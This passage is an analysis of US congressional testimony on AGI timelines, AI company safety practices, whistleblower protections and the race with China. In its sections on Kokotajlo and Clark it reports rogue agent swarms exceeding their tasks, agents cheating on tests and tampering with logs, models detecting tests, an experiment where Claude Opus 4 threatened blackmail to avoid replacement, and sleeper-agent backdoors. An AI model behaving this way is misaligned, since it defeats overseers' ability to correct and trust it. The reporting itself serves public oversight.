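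Saunders also said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Experts can already do much of that work, so this is a lesser danger than the one Amodei had described to the same subcommittee, in which AI would enable many more people to carry out an attack. Later in the hearing, Saunders said the more serious threshold was a model that could help novices make biological weapons, and that OpenAI was not ready for one.

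Saunders gave his most informative forecast near the end, when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to say when AI would be as smart as people. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said that when he had thought about it, there was "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He added that it would probably take longer, and that many people at OpenAI would say similar things.

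Saunders gave no probability for the "as little as three years" in his prepared testimony. From his answer to Blumenthal, senators could infer a probability of at least 10% and, since he expected it to take longer, less than 50%. But the two statements describe different events, since an AI system that could launch devastating cyberattacks might be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs. Saunders also seemed to be recalling what he had thought when he was deciding whether to leave OpenAI. He resigned in February 2024, so his three years may have begun before the hearing.

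He said he had resigned because he did not want to work for a company that failed to take a 10% chance seriously. If the danger did not arrive in three years, he expected it in five or ten. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, then said that the date mattered little for policy. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system.

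### Why they thought OpenAI was unprepared

Saunders's most specific accusation was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not describe the flaws or say whether OpenAI had fixed them, and the company had no witness on the panel to reply. But he was under oath, and investigators could have checked the claim. The accusation matters more if AGI is near, because foreign governments would badly want to steal an AGI system.

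Saunders also described the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which grew out of the alignment team he had joined. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train current systems by having people reward behaviour that looks right, which fails when a system learns to fool the people judging it or to hide bad behaviour until after release. The team was supposed to find better methods, which Saunders said its members had to figure out as they went along. He said its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He left before the leaders did, so he could have seen the struggle himself but would have learned of the team's end from outside the company.

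Blumenthal read out a public statement by Jan Leike, one of those leaders and Saunders's former manager. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that the company should put much more effort into security and safety for its next generation of models. Leike had joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, but he described the same problems as Saunders and had held a more senior position.

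Saunders told senators that OpenAI often promised customers a release date and only then decided how much safety work to do. He said the company was also reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow down its researchers. If so, OpenAI would not delay a launch five weeks away for a test that took eight weeks, even if everyone at the company thought the test mattered.

Toner wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked for details, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to coordinate on safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's products. In that board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. Later, OpenAI launched the voice assistant GPT-4o the day before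 a Google event that could have overshadowed the launch, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments.

These examples show how commercial pressure can weaken a safety process, but they provide little evidence of what Toner saw herself. Microsoft, not OpenAI, bypassed the joint board, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o after she had left. Confidentiality obligations limited what she could add.

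Hawley asked Toner about Altman's 2023 testimony to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested each new system extensively, brought in outside experts and put safety monitoring in place. Toner said that the description could be accurate, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. A company could truthfully say that its safety team had worked on a product whether the team helped design it from the beginning or got a few weeks to improve it before launch.

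In her written statement, Toner said researchers had no agreed way to measure how fast AI was approaching AGI, compare models' abilities or assess their risks. She called the methods that companies used to make chatbots safer "bandaids" and did not expect them to keep working as the underlying systems became smarter. Companies often cited the immaturity of this science as a reason to delay regulation. Toner pointed out that it had not stopped them from building the systems and releasing them to hundreds of millions of people.

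Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner replied that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. By that reasoning, most of the charge that the companies were not ready depends on the forecasts. A research programme that will take ten years to produce reliable safety methods is too slow if AGI arrives in three years but may be fast enough if it arrives in twenty. The security flaws are an exception, because the theft of GPT-4 would have been a loss whenever AGI arrived.

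### Why employees could not easily speak up

Saunders told Blumenthal that departing OpenAI staff would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left in 2024, giving up millions of dollars, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Changing those agreements would not have solved the whole problem. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In Hendrix's transcript, Toner explains that no law required AI companies to take many of the precautions she thought necessary, so an employee who saw a company skip them might have nothing illegal to report. The employee would then have to guess whether, for example, the concern was financial enough for protection under securities law. Saunders said staff also did not know which part of government had people who could understand a technical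 warning and act on it.

He appended to his written testimony a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he and other current and former AI company employees had signed. The signatories asked companies to make four promises:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
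- They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The last promise would have been the most burdensome for the companies. The signatories accepted that staff should use confidential channels first if adequate ones existed, but wanted staff to be free to go public until such channels were in place. In his testimony, Saunders asked Congress to write protections into law for reporting suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes.

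By September 2026 some employees were speaking openly about the danger. Kokotajlo quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Hawley wrote to Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just said publicly that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. So fear had not silenced everyone, but giving an opinion about extinction is legally safer than revealing a security flaw or an unsafe release, and Congress needs employees' help mainly with those confidential facts.

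### What Saunders and Toner asked for

Both witnesses supported the framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted, and their own requests overlapped.

| Subject | Saunders | Toner |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Compulsory transparency | Compulsory reports on training data, tests, risk management, internal use and real-world incidents |
| Outside checks | Third-party tests before and after release, with shared results | Audits of some systems, and a federal authority to license the auditors |
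| Whistleblowers | A clear point of contact and legal protection | Legal channels for safety concerns that existing law does not cover |
| Government's role | An independent oversight organisation | More technical staff and more funding for research on measurement and safety |
| Liability | No specific request | Clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm |

Toner saw audits as a compromise between secrecy and full publication. A company would show confidential material to an approved auditor, who could tell the government whether the company's claims were true. Without audits, legislators had to rely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before and after release. In Hendrix's transcript, Toner welcomed the agreement but said its success would depend on details such as when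 testers got access and what they could examine.

Both also wanted rules that would become stricter as AI advanced. Toner called these "if-then commitments," under which a developer must take certain precautions if its model gains a certain dangerous ability. Companies had already adopted voluntary versions, but Saunders told Blumenthal that no law would make a company keep them if it had spent billions on a model and still had unresolved safety concerns. He wanted Congress to set the requirements early so that companies would know what to prepare for.

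An if-then rule is useful to legislators who can't agree on when AGI will arrive, because it imposes little on companies until a test finds the danger. But it works only if the test is reliable. Toner herself had said that the science of measuring AI was extremely immature, and Saunders had warned that developers might miss dangerous abilities. The stricter rules therefore depended on the measurement research she had requested and the outside testing he had called for.

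Toner and Saunders expected companies to object that regulation would slow innovation. Toner said that, as she understood it, rules making banks pay for credit card fraud had led them to develop better card security. Saunders argued that a disaster would damage the industry more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power. Toner also doubted that regulation would give China the lead. Chinese companies already faced heavy regulation, economic trouble and American controls on chip exports, and she thought they were far from ready to overtake the United States.

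### Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI research

In September 2026 Kokotajlo told the Senate that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI, and he now led the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. He and his team thought the companies could succeed "any year now", and he personally guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would by the end of 2028.

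Automated AI research differs from AGI because it covers only one kind of work. An AI system that could design experiments, write the code and analyse the results might be no use in a hospital or on a building site, so it would not meet the definition of AGI that Saunders had used. AI research may also be easier to automate than most jobs because it happens on computers, researchers can often measure whether a change has improved a model, and AI companies have a strong reason to start with their own work. Someone could therefore agree with Kokotajlo's 50% estimate and still expect AGI to arrive years after AI research is automated.

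Kokotajlo based the forecast partly on progress in coding. He told senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies had begun to train it to do the whole research process. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he had not seen this firsthand. Even if the claim is right, AI researchers do more than write code. They also decide which ideas deserve a large experiment, notice suspicious results and abandon unpromising projects, and success at coding does not show how soon AI will be good at these tasks.

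Fist, Khan and colleagues took a similar view of the trend to Kokotajlo's but did not accept all his conclusions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they judged that there was empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They were less sure how much this automation would speed up AI progress or whether it would pose severe risks.

### How he got from automated research to superintelligence

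That summer, about a thousand AI agents calling themselves "the Swarm" had attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo began by saying that with automated research, the big companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People at the companies currently manage AI systems much as a manager supervises employees. He expected them to become more like a board of directors whose company employs only AI. They would depend on AI-written explanations as the work sped up and each generation of systems helped build a more capable one.

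In the statement that Kokotajlo quoted, Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage properly with models' explanations of their work. At the same hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that agents worked so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision was often impossible, and that companies were relying on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

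It is much less certain that automation would speed up research enough to produce superintelligence soon. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week. If it replaces the researchers with 200,000 AI agents, it still has only enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week, and the agents need chips too. Progress might accelerate dramatically if the agents could choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, but the improvement could be modest if progress depends mainly on running many large experiments.

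He also feared that the AI systems doing the research would pursue their own goals and hide it. In his account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks, although they had apparently had some alignment training and reasonable scores on alignment tests. Those tests had not predicted the failure that caused the harm. Painter gave senators similar evidence, saying that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide it, including by trying to interfere with logs, according to Liu.

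Kokotajlo expected such failures to become harder to detect, for three reasons. AI systems increasingly recognised when someone was testing them, so good behaviour in a test would soon be little evidence of how they behaved elsewhere. Reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, was becoming a less reliable way to follow its thinking. Systems were also rapidly becoming superhuman at hacking, so they might be able to remove evidence of their actions.

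Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research supported the point about written reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," according to Liu's report. The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand.

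Kokotajlo's warning is difficult to test because AI systems may be able to behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Good results are therefore only weak evidence against it, while bad results support it. He could still be right, just as a dishonest employee can pass an interview. But outsiders have to judge the risk mainly from incidents that companies discover and disclose.

### His two requests

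Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said several rogue swarms had operated at OpenAI and at least one had seriously compromised the company's infrastructure, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. Painter, of METR, also asked companies and the government to publish more about AI systems' abilities, their safeguards and incidents in which agents misbehaved.

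Then he asked the government to shift computing power away from automating AI research. Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power on AI research and development. He gave 10% as an example of a lower share. A company that cut its share from 50% to 10% could use the freed 40% of its computing power to serve customers, lower its prices or work on safety.

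If a shortage of chips limits research, AI progress may not accelerate as sharply as he fears, which weakens his case for a rapid route to superintelligence. But that limit also makes this proposal more practical, because a cut in computing power will slow progress. Both the agents and their experiments need chips, so a company with fewer chips for research could run fewer of each.

A limit on the share of computing power used for AI research would weaken as companies grew. A company that increased its total computing power fivefold would have as much for research at 10% as it previously had at 50%. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI research, since a safety experiment may involve training a model, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. A company could easily relabel its work unless inspectors understood it, which gives Kokotajlo another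 reason to ask for transparency.

Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that the industry should "pace the frontier", but Kokotajlo told senators that they had not meaningfully done so. He suggested telling a real slowdown from regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself, by checking whether measured progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. The government would need a trustworthy way to measure that progress. Two years earlier, Toner had told senators that there was no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI.

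Fist and colleagues also proposed moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only after AI had passed a threshold for severe risk that the government would set in advance. They were not sure the benefits of slowing down outweighed the drawbacks. Kokotajlo wanted the shift to begin at once. His broader programme, *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes further. Lawfare describes it as a policy path for delaying superintelligence.

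### What the witnesses saw for themselves

The three former insiders had different kinds of evidence for their main claims.

| Claim | Witness | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders | Seen at work |
| OpenAI promised release dates before deciding how much safety work to do | Saunders | Seen at work |
| Many insiders expect AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three | Toner | Contact with people in the industry |
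| AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Saunders | A public announcement and his judgement |
| AI writes almost all the code at leading companies | Kokotajlo | A claim about a time after he left OpenAI |
| Automated AI research has about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo | Judgement about a trend |
| It would probably not be safe | Kokotajlo | Judgement, with some support from the Hugging Face attack |

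The three former insiders' eyewitness evidence is strongest on how OpenAI behaved and weakest on when dangerous AI would arrive. Insiders might know more than outsiders about timing if they have seen unreleased models or internal measurements of progress, but none of the three gave senators evidence of that kind. Saunders relied on a model that OpenAI announced publicly seven months after he resigned. All three had worked with the people building these systems and knew how seriously they took short timelines. That is useful, but it is better evidence of what those people believed than of what would happen.

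Those beliefs are some evidence because the people who hold them understand the technology, but the beliefs are not independent of one another. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible is unlikely to join a company that exists to build it, and colleagues who see the same results and discuss them every day tend to reach similar conclusions. A hundred researchers at one company who all expect AGI within ten years are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred experts who reached that view separately.

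The complaints about safety have a different selection bias. People who thought OpenAI was handling the risks well had less reason to resign or testify, so the panel was likely to contain critics. But Saunders's account of security and release dates was specific enough for investigators to check, and Mitchell and Harris described similar pressure on safety staff at other companies. The evidence that commercial deadlines constrained safety work does not depend on anyone's prediction of when AGI will arrive.

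Most of what Saunders and Toner requested would still be useful if their colleagues' short timelines were wrong. Secure models, competent auditors and protection for whistleblowers would help with the AI of 2024, and Toner made this argument for her own proposals. The case for Kokotajlo's limit on computing power depends much more on his forecast. If automated research is decades away, or speeds up progress only a little, the limit would delay useful discoveries for little gain in safety. If he is right about its timing and danger, waiting for proof could leave the government trying to slow down research that people no longer understand.

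## Executives who forecast rapid progress and asked Congress to help America win

Kokotajlo told senators in 2026 that AI companies should slow down because they might soon automate their own research. More than a year earlier, executives of the same companies had given Congress equally short timelines and asked for help to build faster. They argued that if AI that rivals human experts was only a few years away, the United States had to build it before China did.

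Altman made this case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a more cautious version to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, urged a House committee in April to help America reach AGI first, though he was much less specific about the date than the other two.

### Altman's date and his reasons for it

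In his written testimony, Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI, by its own loose definition, "during President Trump's time in office". He left the date out of his spoken opening. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he set his script aside and talked about the attic in St. Louis where he learned to program.

Altman's spoken answers about the pace of change were vaguer than his written statement, in which he was confident of AGI within four years. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked how the industry could soften job losses, and Altman said that nobody knew exactly how fast things would go but that "it feels like it could be pretty fast". John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, a supposed point after which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Altman spoke of tools that would help create their own successors and of a new era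 of human history, but he gave no year.

In writing, he supported the forecast with three claims about how AI improves:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. Computers need less and less time to beat people at a new benchmark, or standard test. The typical wait has shrunk from 20 years to five, and then to one or two.

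On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain. Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave runs data centres for AI developers, told the hearing that the computing power needed for advanced models had grown about 100,000-fold since 2018. By Altman's rule, that growth produced five equal gains in intelligence, and a sixth would require another tenfold increase. This explains why a company that expects AGI soon wants so many chips and power stations. Altman thought investors would keep paying because each equal gain would be worth far more than the one before.

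To illustrate the second claim, he said the price per token (the small unit of text that models read and write) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only about 30-fold over those roughly eighteen months. The drop he cited was about five times as large, so his rule is a rough average at best.

None of the three claims implies a date. A forecaster could get one from the first only by knowing how many more tenfold increases separate the models of 2025 from human level, and Altman did not give a number. The third covers only tests that people can score, and those tests, like the competition Saunders cited, leave out much professional work. Altman may have had better evidence inside OpenAI, but he did not describe any to the committee.

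He also made predictions for individual years. He said that in 2025 OpenAI would release agents that could make a doctor's appointment or help run a business, as well as tools for sophisticated software engineering. In 2026 AI "may" unlock scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments, and in 2027 robots "could" take on routine physical tasks. His most definite predictions were for 2025 and concerned his own company's products. His predictions stop in 2027 and don't describe the arrival of AGI.

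The other three executives on the panel gave no date for AGI, either in their opening remarks or when the chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked each of them how close China was. Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD called AI a race in which leadership was "absolutely not guaranteed". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the industry was emphatically not trying to build machines that would outperform people in all their jobs. But by the definition of AGI that Saunders had given senators, Microsoft's partner OpenAI was aiming for something close to that.

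### What he asked for

Altman asked mainly for infrastructure. He told senators that once robots could make chips and networking equipment cheaply, the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy, so he could think of no long-term investment more important than energy. He expected natural gas to supply most of the extra power at first and hoped for advanced nuclear power later. He also wanted faster permits, more chip manufacturing in the United States, entry for the best foreign researchers, and certainty about what data companies may use to train models. The following month, OpenAI repeated the call for broad investment in energy and supply chains in comments to a House working group, according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025).

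Slow permits look much worse when the forecast date is near. Smith said that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24. The hearing was 44 months before the end of Altman's window, so a company that applied the next day could have spent half of that time waiting for one permit.

Altman wanted a single, light federal framework for AI regulation, though two years earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He said complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad". When Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of government approval before release would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

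When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, though he had grown more afraid of policy that went too far. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations, Altman said external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. He was less keen on government standards. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, and Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out standards before a government body adopted them.

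Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, wrote that Altman's testimony lacked references to AI safety, in stark contrast to his 2023 appearance. His written statement does include a short passage on safety, in which he said that AGI must be safe to reach its potential and that OpenAI relentlessly tests its models for weaknesses. He described safety as the company's job and did not ask Congress to act on it.

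### Clark's date and Anthropic's evidence

Clark gave an earlier date than Altman, writing that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". The forecast came from a March filing to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" on current research trajectories. Clark described powerful AI to the committee with little more than the image of a country of geniuses. Anthropic was more precise in its summary of the filing, where it wrote that powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.

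Clark's dates varied in his spoken testimony, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that extremely powerful systems would be built in the next 18 months or so, and that "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive." That is a much stronger claim than "could be buildable". Soon afterwards he told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, to expect very powerful systems in "single-digit years", which could mean 2034. Later he said Congress should be ready in three or four years to discuss how the technology was changing society, and then he returned to late 2026 or early 2027.

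Clark's answers are consistent if he meant that a company would first build such a system around the end of 2026 and that society would feel the effects later, but he never said so. A member who remembered only one answer could have left thinking the deadline was eighteen months away, or nine years, depending on the answer.

He did not show how Anthropic had arrived at its date. The best evidence of fast progress in his testimony was meant to show that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was behind. Anthropic had tested how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and an update in May.

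| Who did the work | Date of the model | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 26.25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.4% |
| Updated DeepSeek R1 | May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | Not applicable | 400% |

Anthropic's best result rose in seven months from about 26% to 200%, half the engineer's figure. This matters for automated AI research because making training faster is part of a researcher's job. But the test covers only one well-defined task that a computer can time, and Anthropic both designed the test and reported the result. Two results from one company cannot show when AI will match Nobel Prize winners.

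Clark estimated from such tests that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. The gap varied widely by skill. On the training task, the May 2025 version did not match what Claude could do seven months earlier. On the hardest questions from one test about biological weapons, R1 did better than Anthropic's newest models. It also refused only 4 of 24 dangerous questions about such weapons, while the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

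### Clark's requests on chips and testing

Clark wanted Congress to strengthen controls on exports of advanced chips to China and to restrict exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He told the committee that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute" and that for two and a half years every leading AI company had underestimated how much computing power it needed. He asked for more technical staff at the Commerce Department, which designs and enforces the controls. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China the previous year.

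Export controls take time to work. Beall said the government imposed chip controls in 2022 but took a long time to enforce them, and Clark himself wrote that their full effect had yet to appear. If the late-2026 forecast is right, a new rule might come too late to matter much, but catching smugglers under the existing rules could help within months. Su also warned senators that developers can get a lot done without the best chips.

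The second kind of request was for safety testing. Clark wanted the government to build up its own capacity to test models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The tests would cover national security threats and the possibility that a system acts against its creators' wishes. He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had seen this in real use.

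Clark concluded that America could manage such risks at home but not in China. He cited the fact that American companies study the behaviour and publish what they find, though no law required them to. He gave Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, the same reason not to worry. Clark also admitted that developers can hide a "sleeper agent" in a model, a behaviour that starts only when the model receives a trigger phrase, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for one.

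Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside testing should be compulsory for some high-risk uses. Clark said it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That would have left about six months before he expected powerful AI. Amodei had asked Congress to make testing compulsory in 2023, based on a longer forecast of two to three years.

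Anthropic changed its position later that year. In June 2026, it asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to block state rules unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

Clark also wanted federal agencies, especially the intelligence services, to adopt AI much faster, and he asked for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. According to figures Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, gave at the hearing, the United States had added only slightly more than that in 2024, while China had added more than 400 gigawatts.

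### The argument from a race with China

Neither executive set the argument out step by step, but it needs three premises:

1. AI that rivals human experts will exist within a few years.
2. The country that is ahead at that time will gain an advantage that its rival cannot easily reverse.
3. Regulation would slow American developers enough to cost them the lead.

If all three are true, Congress should speed up construction and be very wary of new rules.

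Witnesses who wanted America to win differed on how soon powerful AI would arrive. In Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025), Schmidt says AI more intelligent than people could emerge by 2035 and will certainly come "in our lifetimes". He urged Congress to rebuild domestic chip manufacturing, and in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) he called AI and energy "inextricably linked" imperatives. Schmidt's date leaves more time for these projects than Clark's date of early 2027. By Amodei's earlier estimate of how long it takes to move chip production, new factories would be ready by 2035 but not by early 2027.

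The second premise depends on what winning the race means. Smith thought it meant having the rest of the world adopt your technology, since countries that build on one supplier's systems find it hard to switch. He cited Huawei, the Chinese company whose 5G equipment proved hard to displace. Altman agreed that adoption mattered and added that products improve as more people use them. This is a good commercial argument, but it doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon.

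Clark and Beall were more concerned with what the AI itself could do. Beall warned that a datacenter full of geniuses might invent new missiles and missile defences. But if China got a similar system six months later, America's lead would not be decisive unless it had used those months to do something lasting, such as automating AI research and pulling further ahead. Clark did not tell the committee what that lasting step would be.

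Altman cited Europe as evidence for the third premise. He said OpenAI often launched products everywhere except the European Union and a handful of other countries, because models had to go through a long process there that left users months behind. This shows that approval rules delay customers' access, but not that they delay research. The effect on a national lead depends on how a rule works.

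Suppose America leads by 26 weeks and a law requires eight weeks of testing before each release. If companies keep working on the next model during testing, each American release comes eight weeks late, and the lead in released models falls to 18 weeks and stays there. If testing also delays work on the next model, the delays add up, and after three generations the lead is only two weeks.

Clark denied that there was a trade-off between safety and speed when Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked about one. He compared AI to cars, which sell better because airbags and seat belts make buyers feel safe. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst on the panel, thought that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow America down. Clark came closer to this view when Khanna asked about compulsory testing, saying the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as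 quickly as possible. The car comparison works for faults that buyers can see, but few customers will pay extra for a model because it is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

### Where Altman and Clark disagreed

| Subject | Altman, May 2025 | Clark, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | AGI by January 2029, "confident" | Powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Testing | Outside testers valuable; approval before release "disastrous" | More federal testing now; too early to make it compulsory |
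| State laws | One light federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules | A federal framework, with states free to act if Congress does not |
| Chips | More production at home, and American chips in use worldwide | Tighter limits on exports to China |

Clark gave an earlier date than Altman and wanted the government to do more, so their timelines cannot explain their disagreement. Clark held that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because the winner also had to be able to control what it built. In Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), published before the hearing, he said America would still have a great deal of other work to do beyond winning the race. Altman agreed that AGI had to be safe but left ensuring its safety to the companies.

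Altman thought a patchwork of state laws would slow companies at the worst possible time. Clark also preferred a federal law, but he told Moulton that the timeline was so short that Congress should keep every option open, including state action. He feared that an accident with no law in place would provoke extreme overregulation. Beall gave the example of nuclear power, where he said lax early rules may have led to an accident and then to an overreaction that deprived the country of much of its nuclear energy.

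### Why a short timeline also supports controls

CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, given by a witness from the Georgetown centre where Toner works, starts from the same forecasts. It quotes Amodei's prediction of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, Altman's date for AGI, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's estimate of three to five years. The witness argued that the government has equally critical interests in protecting the companies' secrets and in understanding and monitoring what they build, and that it could do both at once.

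This is the best reply to the race argument because it accepts the first premise and most of the second. If a company may soon have the equivalent of a country of geniuses, the government has good reason to find out what its AI systems can do before a rival steals them or they escape control. Beall similarly said there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time" to keep superintelligence under control. America could win the first and lose the second. He wanted a classified programme to test for weapons risks and loss of control, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

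Clark conceded much of this when he discussed automated research. He said nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail, and that a country that did not fix such problems would lose the race.

Altman was nervous about adopting standards too early, because a bad standard can set an industry back and a short timeline gives officials less time to write a good one. That is a serious objection to requiring government approval before every release, which can delay each one by weeks and relies on tests that experts had yet to agree on. It is a much weaker objection to stronger security for model weights, reports of dangerous incidents, or access for government testers while a company keeps working, and better security would also protect America's lead.

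## Witnesses who told Congress that AGI was distant or the wrong priority

The case for racing to AGI and the case for controlling it both assume that it may come soon. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman in May 2023, told senators that AGI was a long way off. That September, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even the best AI systems were far from human intelligence.

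Christina Montgomery of IBM, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, wanted Congress to deal with harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, faked images and election lies. None of them gave a date for AGI.

People who think AGI is distant often also think it is the wrong priority for Congress, but neither view implies the other. Marcus expected AGI to take a long time and still wanted a powerful new regulator immediately. Harris thought Congress needed to pass the same rules no matter when AGI arrived.

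### Marcus's fifty years

Asked about jobs, Marcus said he expected AGI to replace a large fraction of them in the long run, but that "we're not that close" to it, despite the media hype. He imagined people in 20 years looking back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable, weak at reasoning and unable to plan properly. In Hendrix's transcript, his estimate for AGI is "maybe let's say it's 50 years", which would be 2073.

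Marcus seems to have chosen a round number to illustrate a point. He attached no probability to it, and he had just said that nobody knew whether AI would take 10 years or 100 to reduce the number of jobs. When Blumenthal asked how soon AI that was aware of itself or taught itself would be practical, Marcus said he had no idea when AI would become self-aware. But he said that current systems already improved themselves modestly, and that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in 20. An AI that could redesign itself by 2025 might well reach human level long before 2073, and Marcus did not reconcile the two estimates.

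His reasons deserve more attention than his number. He gave the senators three:

- **Current systems made things up.** A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.
- **They had no general understanding of harm.** Developers collected examples of harmful requests and trained the system to spot similar ones, so it could miss a harm unlike any of the examples. Marcus thought that fixing this might require new technology.
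- **Nobody outside the companies could tell what they had learned and what they had memorised.** If the material in a test also appears in the training data, a high score says little about how the model will handle something new. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on.

These faults support a long timeline only if larger models would still have them. Marcus suspected that they would. He complained that funding bigger models was the popular choice, and he wanted money for AI that could reason about what it was doing. Ten weeks later Amodei based his forecast on the opposite expectation, that more chips and better algorithms would keep producing new abilities. They disagreed mostly about whether the methods of 2023 needed more resources or needed to be replaced.

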